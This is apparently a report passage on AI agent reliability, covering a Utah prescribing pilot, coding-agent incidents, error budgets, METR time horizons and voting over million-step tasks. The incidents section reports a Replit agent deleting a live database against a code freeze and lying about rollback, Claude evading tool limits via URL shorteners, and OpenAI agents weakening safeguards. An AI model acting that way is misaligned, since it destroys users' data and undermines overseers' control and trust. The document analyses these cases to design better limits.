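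An agreement rate also counts a slightly too strong cream and a dangerous drug as equal failures. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. If that rate applies to the 10,000 or more cases the company says it tested, there could have been 400 disagreements, and the state would learn more from the worst ten than from the percentage. Utah does have Doctronic's disagreements scored for risk, and the published ratings range from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

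A high agreement rate is reasonable evidence that the AI isn't making frequent, obvious mistakes. To test for less obvious ones, physicians could interview some patients themselves and decide on treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation. Nolla's first stage could also measure how often two physicians agree. If they agree on only 94% of cases, a 95% target would require the AI to agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. Meeting that target would not mean that 95% of the AI's prescriptions were right.

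## Coding agents that can change live systems

Utah decided in advance which drugs an AI could prescribe and when physicians could check its prescriptions less. Companies that use coding agents, which write and run software, mostly make these decisions themselves. Some have tightened their limits only after an agent damaged a live system, one that people already depend on.

### Three incidents and the limits that changed

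In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the live system was not supposed to change. The agent had also received repeated instructions not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, but it deleted the live database anyway. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent also produced fake data and test results, and wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

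Replit already had a rollback feature, and The Stack pointed out that it was documented as covering database changes. Lemkin tried it against the agent's advice and got the data back, according to the technology writer Jack Vanlightly. The deletion was reversible, but Lemkin could easily have treated it as permanent. Rollbacks also discard every change since the last saved version. A shop that takes 400 orders an hour and restores a six-hour-old copy loses 2,400 orders.

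Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion "should never be possible", the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reported. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists the company's fixes as separate databases and safer rollbacks. Separating the databases matters more, because an agent with access only to a test database cannot delete the live one. The code freeze was an instruction, which the agent could ignore.

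Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases involving its model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

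In most of these cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures. It thinks clearer task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures. That is plausible, but Replit's agent broke clear instructions.

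OpenAI took more drastic action in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report from OpenAI, says the company shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with significant extra restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Limiting one model can move the work to another, so a limit on a dangerous action has to cover every model that could take that action.

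None of the three companies responded by setting a maximum error rate. They restricted what their agents could reach.

### Why OpenAI delegates work at a 46% success rate

Companies still give coding agents a lot of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. In October, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

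Many of these tasks fail or need help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the shares that agents completed without human intervention, from a second OpenAI report in November:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether researchers' tasks had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which can make a large difference to the success rate. For example, if the classifier could judge 70 out of 100 tasks and 46% of those succeeded, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The November figures come from an updated method but are still estimates.

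The 46% success rate also excludes tasks that succeeded after a person stepped in, so fewer than 54% of tasks failed. The September report found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The overall success rate for tasks of that length was therefore more than double the rate without help.

From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March does not measure improvement in the agents alone. If an agent did only these two kinds of work and its success rate on each stayed fixed, its average would be 25% with no monitoring tasks and 46% with monitoring as 39% of its tasks. Monitoring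 did grow notably between January and August, but researchers also began delegating longer and more complex tasks, which would tend to lower the average.

A success rate near half is tolerable when a person can check the result quickly and a failed attempt does no damage. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the task by hand. At a 46% success rate, the researcher spends an average of 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours. The agent saves time whenever its success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the task time, which is 11% here.

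The saving can disappear if the researcher misses failures. If the researcher misses one failure in five, and each missed failure takes ten hours to repair before someone redoes the task, the average rises to just over three hours. OpenAI missed errors in mathematical results from an internal model that it released on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports.

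Pass@k can also be the right measure here. Four independent attempts at a 46% success rate would give a researcher a 91% chance of at least one good result. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reasons. The researcher would also have to check up to four results. If the agent were working on a live database, each extra attempt would add to the risk of deleting it.

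### How far benchmark forecasts differ from internal results

A company with no internal data might use benchmarks to decide how long a task it can delegate. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate that length. Naam compares time horizons, which are the lengths of task, measured in human working time, that an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. The benchmark estimates convert a general capability score called ECI to the time-horizon scale of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

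At 80% success, the estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the leading models on 1 September, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

The direction of the gap is believable because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can score, while research often depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of the evaluations useful.

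The size of the gap is much less certain. The 26.7 hours was converted from another score, not measured directly by METR. OpenAI's figures also count a task as unfinished if a researcher stepped in, even if the agent might have succeeded alone, whereas nobody steps in during a benchmark. Some real tasks may also be impossible, which is one of three objections that Naam lists and responds to.

An 80% horizon is also hard to estimate from tasks that agents mostly fail. Fitting a standard S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two October success rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, fairly close to Naam's figure. But if the rate for the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the same method would give 28 minutes. Results for short tasks would make the estimate more stable.

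Even if Naam's ratios are several times too high, benchmark forecasts are a poor basis for a reliability requirement. A ratio of 33 and a horizon of 12 minutes imply a benchmark estimate of 6.6 hours. A manager who relied on that estimate would expect agents to complete about 80% of six-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. The company would learn more by testing agents on a few dozen of its own tasks and having someone check the results.

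### Limits on reading, writing, spending and deleting

The risk of a coding task is hard to predict. An agent asked to fix a login page might read customer records, change code, rent a server and delete an old database table. Limits on actions apply to each of these steps, whatever the original request was.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* names three factors that determine how closely to monitor an agent: stakes, reversibility and affordances. Stakes are higher if the agent can alter critical code or see financial data than if it summarises documents. Payments, deletions and sent messages are hard to reverse, while actions in a test environment are easy to reverse. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions can fail in more ways than one that follows a fixed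 workflow.

These factors have to be considered together. A message to a colleague is irreversible, but a mistake in it is usually harmless. A faulty change to a payment system may be easy to reverse and still cost a great deal in the hour before anyone notices. For a coding agent at the online shop from the first section, the limits might look like this:

| Action | Possible lasting harm | Limit |
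|---|---|---|
| Read | Customer data reaches an outsider | Access only to the data the task needs, and no open internet |
| Write | A faulty change corrupts live orders | Free use of a test copy, but a saved version and a tested rollback before any live change |
| Spend | Money goes to the wrong person | A cap on each payment and on the daily total |
| Delete | The only copy of a record is lost | The agent marks records, and a person deletes them 30 days later |

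Reading data can lead to harm that nobody can undo, such as leaking a customer's address to an outsider. This risk comes from combining access to private data with a way to send it out, so removing either one greatly reduces it.

An agent that spends money needs a limit on each payment and a limit on its daily total. With only the $200 limit per refund from the first section, the refund agent could still pay out $2 million over a day's 10,000 requests, twice the shop's reserve. A daily cap of $50,000 would prevent this, though it would also stop legitimate refunds on an unusually busy day.

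The system that carries out an action should enforce the limits on that action. If the database account an agent uses lacks permission to delete tables, the database will reject the command even if the agent ignores its instructions. A restriction inside one tool is weaker, as Claude's use of URL shorteners shows. The agent should also lack permission to change its own monitoring. EconoTimes reports that in October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

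Permissions are also less useful if several agents share one account, because each can then do whatever any of them needs to do. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) links to another VentureBeat survey, in which 22 of 37 companies that enforced permissions for agents still had agents sharing credentials. With so few companies, the true share could plausibly be from about 44% to 75%, but even 44% would be a serious weakness.

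Setting limits by action can make human review more manageable. If an agent takes 300 actions during a task and three are irreversible, a person can approve those three and leave the rest to automatic checks. Someone who had to approve all 300 would probably stop reading them. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm people or miss critical failures, and that it can cost about as much as deploying the agent.

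### Error budgets and irreversible actions

Software operations teams commonly use an error budget to decide how much failure to allow, a practice Google's engineers popularised. A team sets a target, such as keeping its service available 99.9% of the time over 30 days. The remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes, is the error budget. The team can keep releasing new features until it uses up the budget, after which it stops most releases and works on stability.

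An error budget suits many of a coding agent's actions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 small changes a month to a shop's website, and managers accept that 0.5% will need reversing, which gives a budget of 50 reversals. If the agent reaches 50 by the tenth of the month, people must approve every change for the rest of the month. Supervision then depends directly on the error rate, so it can increase again after a bad software update.

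The budget works because each failure is small and the team can recover from it. Suppose the same agent also has a one-in-100,000 chance, with each change, of permanently deleting the order database. In about 90% of months this won't happen, and the team won't be able to see the risk from the budget. When it does happen, the deletion counts as just one of the 50 allowed failures.

Giving a database deletion a weight of 1,000 would use up the error budget immediately, but the data would already be gone. Error budgets also encourage teams to take more risk while budget remains. That is sensible when the risk is a few more minutes of downtime, but not when it is the loss of a database.

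A team can block irreversible actions and count the agent's attempts. If the database refuses 12 delete commands in a month, the team learns that the agent tries to delete data, without losing any. A similar warning preceded the Replit incident. In a post that Geeks Around Globe reproduces, Lemkin recalled going back to work that day even though the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". A rule that suspended the agent after its first violation would have stopped it before it deleted the database.

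A month with no blocked attempts, like a short test record with no failures, would prove little, so the block has to stay in place even if it never seems necessary.

### What companies say they allow

VentureBeat surveyed companies in July and August 2026 about letting agents change live systems. It measured the share of companies that already allow "certain production changes" based on automated evaluation results, without human review, or are engineering their systems to permit this within a year. Plumb reports that among companies that deploy autonomous agents, this share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

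In August, 32% of these companies already allowed such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards it. Together these make up the 56%. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future was 42%, up from 20% in July.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop. The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16% worked at organisations without autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 people and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If the July sample was the same size, chance would produce a 19-point gap in fewer than one in 500 pairs of surveys. The gap would be statistically significant as long as the July figure came from more than about 25 people.

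That calculation assumes random samples from the same population, but each VentureBeat survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of its readers and panel members. One known difference is that 53% of August's respondents had the final say on buying AI, compared with 44% in July. This cannot explain the drop, because final buyers were more permissive than average in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among final buyers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

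Other differences between the groups may matter more. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the August survey may have reached different kinds of companies. The July incidents could also have made managers more cautious, but the survey does not establish a cause, and it is weak evidence that companies in general changed their policies within a month.

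The August survey also found that, among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass those tests and then cause a failure that affected customers in the previous 12 months. Passing an internal test is therefore no guarantee, but the 61% is not an error rate. A company that makes 100 releases a year, each with a 1% chance of such a failure, has a 63% chance of at least one. The figure also doesn't distinguish minor failures, such as one confusing chatbot reply, from serious ones, such as the loss of customers' records.

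## METR's time horizons and the fall in success on longer tasks

An agent that rarely fails at any one step can still fail often at a task with many steps. Let e now be the error rate per step. If errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, its chance of completing a task of n steps is

S = (1 − e)^n.

At 99% per step, an agent completes a 5-step task 95% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. Over 500 steps it almost always fails. Solving for e gives the step error rate that a required success rate allows:

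e = 1 − S^(1/n), or about (1 − S)/n when S is close to 1.

An agent that must complete 99% of its 100-step tasks needs a 99.99% success rate per step. The refund agent from the first section takes five steps, so it needs 99.8% per step to complete 99% of its tasks.

The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that can correct its errors. A coding agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, but an agent that has paid the wrong person usually can't undo the mistake. If the coding agent repairs 90% of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

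Errors also tend to cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent makes no fatal errors on half of all tasks and has a 2% chance of a fatal error at each step of the other half. The average is still 1% per step, but the agent completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the risk were the same for every task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, because two agents may take very different numbers of steps on the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that it focuses on length because agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

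An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method METR used before November 2026. The suite has about 230 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. The tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. Each agent usually attempts each task six to eight times.

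METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the predicted success rate, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. To cut the failure rate from 50% to 20%, a manager would have had to give the agent tasks about a tenth as long.

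The human times come from people who had never seen the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. If a task takes a contractor two hours but an experienced employee 40 minutes, a company that measures tasks by its own employees' time will overestimate what the agent can do.

### The November 2026 results

By early 2026, the best agents could do most of METR's tasks, so its time horizon estimates became very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the suite's January 2026 version. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

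On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite with more open-ended and much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

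Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. When METR analyzed the earlier suite, it found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If the new estimates are about as accurate, a task estimated at 40 hours could take a person 10 hours or 160.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

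The week-long horizon also applies mainly to work with a checkable answer. The new suite includes a few tasks that depend on judgment, and in one of them models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Models are improving at this kind of work. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, up from a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it.

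### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

High-stakes uses need far more than 50% or 80% reliability, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on. The results would also depend much more on METR's choice of method and on faulty tasks. For example, if a scoring mistake makes one short task in 50 impossible, even a perfect agent can score only 98%.

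An experiment by METR shows how sensitive time-horizon estimates can be to failures on short tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, so METR changed the data to make it pass every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the fitted curve could drop much more steeply without the failures on short tasks.

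A few failures on easy tasks would change a 99% horizon even more, by a factor of more than ten. If the 80% horizon was 1.1 hours before the change and 2.1 hours after it, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 16 seconds before and more than 4 minutes after.

A 99.9% horizon may not exist. In one alternative it tried, METR assumed that an agent fails at least one task in 200, however short the tasks are. METR based this figure loosely on research into how often people fail at trivial tasks. If agents do have a minimum failure rate near this, shortening their tasks will not be enough to reach 99.9% reliability.

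METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed similar trends. That is a reasonable guess about growth, but it doesn't help a manager who needs to know what an agent can do reliably today.

### Constant and falling hazard rates

Estimating a 99% horizon from METR's data therefore requires an assumption about the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the hazard rate is roughly constant. A constant rate gives the compounding formula with time in place of steps, so an agent with a 50% horizon of T would complete a quarter of tasks of length 2T and an eighth of tasks of length 3T.

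Gus Hamilton tested this idea in January 2026 by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data. Survival analysts, who study how long patients live or machines last, use this curve when the hazard rate may change over time. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has survived the start of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for people, which means that each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter for those agents and about a third for people.

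This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant hazard rate. Ord points out that the better fit alone would prove little, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

The length of task that an agent completes with success rate S is

t = T × (log₂(1/S))^(1/k).

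For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the three values of k give very different results:

| | k = 1 (constant) | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success rate on a 1-hour task | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 45 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

For a fixed 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate makes short tasks less reliable. All three curves have the same number of failures by hour 16, so a curve with fewer late failures must have more early ones. The 99% horizon of 0.6 seconds for people is absurd if taken literally, which suggests that an extrapolation this far from the data deserves little trust.

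Ord notes that k has hardly changed as models improved. Newer models have a lower hazard rate at every point in a task, but the rate still falls in the same way as the task goes on. If k stays the same, the 99% horizon will grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would now have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes if k = 1, or 2 minutes if k = 0.6. If horizons double every 3.6 months, its 99% horizon would reach one hour in about three months if k = 1, or about a year and a half if k = 0.6.

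### Which curve to believe

METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the two differ greatly for very short and very long tasks. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon, this would mean 50 seconds instead of about 17 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

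The gap can be smaller than twentyfold. A logistic curve with the same 50% horizon as the Weibull curve for k = 0.6, and the same slope at that point, gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, nearly five times the Weibull figure. On short tasks, each curve's failure rate is proportional to some power of the task's length. The 99% horizon depends heavily on that power, which researchers must estimate largely from much longer tasks.

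Estimates for a single model are particularly weak. Claude Opus 4.5 had an impressive 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be closer to the human value. Hamilton's estimate was instead close to the other agents', which puzzled Ord. METR also had trouble estimating each model's slope. It tested how well different curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with one slope for all models did best. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's standard method.

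Perhaps no smooth curve fits short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a steady relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For the same reason, an organisation may gain little reliability by giving an agent 3-minute tasks instead of 30-minute ones.

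More data on short tasks could show which curve fits better. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the Weibull curve predicts an error rate of 2.9% on five-minute tasks, and the logistic curve with the matching slope predicts 1.2%. Distinguishing these rates would take roughly 400 different five-minute tasks. That is more than METR's entire earlier suite, but a company that handles thousands of such tasks a day could collect them.

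### Why agents can get worse during a run

Studies that follow agents step by step suggest the opposite. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, step accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.44 within a run, so the share of wrong steps rose by a third. *Beyond pass@1*, which covers ten models and 23,392 episodes, also points to a decline over long tasks.

Step accuracy differs from a hazard rate because an agent can recover from a wrong step. If every wrong step were fatal, an agent with a step accuracy of 0.58 would complete fewer than 1% of ten-step tasks. But more wrong steps late in a run should still mean a rising hazard rate, unless agents also become better at recovering.

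Both findings can be true because METR records whether an agent completed each task, not when it failed. The hazard rate comes from comparing tasks of different lengths. If some tasks are much harder than others, the hazard rate can appear to fall even if it rises during every run.

Suppose an agent starts 500 runs on hard tasks and 500 on easy ones, and every error ends the run. Between step 1 and step 31, the error rate rises steadily from 10% to 15% on the hard tasks and from 0.1% to 0.15% on the easy ones.

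| | Step 1 | Step 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks still running | 500 | 9 |
| Error rate on hard tasks | 10% | 15% |
| Easy tasks still running | 500 | 482 |
| Error rate on easy tasks | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Error rate on all tasks still running | 5.05% | 0.43% |

The agent gets worse at both kinds of task, but the overall error rate falls by more than 90%. By step 31, nearly all the hard runs have failed, and easy ones make up 98% of the runs that haven't. Someone who saw only the success rates for tasks of different lengths would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

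METR's own results contain a mix like this. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. GPT-5 got the same result on every attempt for about two-thirds of the tasks, so the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty.

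This doesn't prove that the mix explains all of the apparent fall. Agents may also make some of their worst mistakes at the start, for example by misunderstanding the request, and longer tasks may contain more routine work. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to record when each run went irreversibly wrong, over many attempts at the same tasks.

### What this means for limits set per task

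A requirement of 99% per task means little unless it also states how long or how complex the task is. An organisation can't tell from a 50% horizon alone whether an agent meets such a requirement. Suppose a refund takes a person five minutes, and the shop considers an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Even if METR's software tasks were a fair guide to refunds, the predicted error rate would be 0.14% with a constant hazard rate and 1.7% with k = 0.6. If a correct refund is worth $5 and a failure costs $500, the break-even error rate is about 1%, so the agent would be worth using under the first assumption but not the second.

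The shop would do better to test the agent on refunds. It could require the agent to handle 300 varied test cases with no failures, which by the rule of three would support an error rate below 1%. An agent with a true error rate of 0.14% would pass about 65% of the time, and one with a rate of 1.7% would pass less than 1% of the time. At five minutes per check, the test would take 25 hours of human work.

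For a long task, an organisation can divide the allowed error rate among the steps, as engineers do with the parts of an industrial safety function. But testing each step with a fresh agent will miss any decline during a run. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and rises steadily to 0.2% by step 100, the agent will complete 86% of 100-step tasks, compared with 90% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%. Testers should therefore include steps from late in real runs, and the organisation should limit the agent to runs no longer than those tested.

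Splitting a long task into shorter runs can raise or lower the chance of success, depending on how the hazard rate changes within a run. If the rate is constant, ten short runs in sequence are exactly as likely to succeed as one long run. Splitting helps if the rate rises, as the step-level studies suggest, but hurts if it really falls. With a 16-hour horizon and k = 0.6, for example, an agent completes 88% of one-hour tasks, but ten six-minute runs, each starting at the higher initial hazard rate, would all succeed only 72% of the time.

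METR's value of k cannot show which of these cases applies, because it may only reflect the mix of tasks. An organisation can find out by running the same tasks both in one go and split into shorter runs. Splitting also lets the organisation check the work between runs, which could matter more than the fresh start.

A limit also has to specify whether one failure spoils the rest of the work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. An agent that handles 1,000 separate refunds at 99.9% reliability gets about one wrong, and the other customers still receive the right amount. If the agent updates a shop's accounts in 1,000 steps, each using the balance from the step before, it has only a 37% chance of reaching the correct final balance at the same reliability per step.

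## A million-step task completed without an error

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has almost no chance of finishing a million steps without an error, according to the compounding formula in the previous section. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed a task of this length without an error, using a small, inexpensive language model. The system split the task into single steps, asked the model about each step several times and chose the answer by vote.

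### How the experiment worked

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

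Meyerson and colleagues used a new agent for each move. Each agent received only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next agent. The strategy left the agent little to decide. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk.

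For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Long answers were a sign of confusion, with the error rate rising from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten above about 700 tokens.

The group had first tested several models on a sample of moves to project the cost of the full run. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors per move, but OpenAI's cheaper gpt-4.1-mini needed only a few votes to make up the difference and saved thousands of dollars. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable. The full run with gpt-4.1-mini used at least three model calls per move, more than 3.1 million in total, and solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

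One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. By the rule of three, a million correct decisions in a row imply an error rate after voting below about three in a million, but that bound alone does not guarantee that a second run would succeed. The case for the method therefore also depends on the mathematics of the vote.

### Why a few extra votes are enough

Suppose each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the vote ends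 correctly. The probability of a correct decision is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For a model that is right 99% of the time, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions per million steps | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 10,000 | Almost zero | 1 |
| 2 | 102 | Almost zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 34% | 3.1 |
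| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Increasing the lead k from 3 to 4 costs a third more and raises the chance of a perfect run from about one in three to 99%. The model in the experiment erred on only about one move in 1,000, so the same formula gives it a 99.9% chance of a perfect run with k = 3.

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by p/(1 − p), which is 99 here, so the task can be 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A billion steps would need about one and a half more votes per step than a million. But the number of votes needed rises steeply as p approaches 50%. At p = 60%, a 99% chance of completing a million steps without an error would take a lead of 46 votes and an average of 230 votes per step.

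Voting on single steps is also much cheaper than voting on long sequences of steps. If each agent made 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, two agents' answers would almost never match in full, and by the paper's formula the cost would rise more than 10,000-fold.

### Splitting the work and comparing the answers

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because its solution was in the prompt and a short program could have produced every move. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, since they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. Most agents have to do both. A coding agent looking for a bug, for example, has to see the result of each step before it can choose the next.

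In a preliminary experiment, the group also let agents decide how to split up the work. Some agents broke a multiplication into smaller problems, some solved these, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right. The agents handed work to one another successfully, though on problems with exact answers.

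Voting works only if the system can tell when two answers are the same. Two agents that both propose a refund of $43.20 agree, but two correct emails to the customer will rarely match word for word. Another model could judge whether the emails mean the same thing, but it would add errors of its own. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the million-step run as an example of its theory of cross-checking, but leaves out general debate between agents because the agents' messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

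### Programs and models that fail together

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that every step has the same p. Suppose a model averages 99% accuracy because it always fails on 1% of steps and never on the rest. Voting would correct none of its errors. If the right answer has a 40% chance on some step and one wrong answer has 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten reduces that to less than 2%. A per-step average doesn't distinguish these cases from those where voting works.

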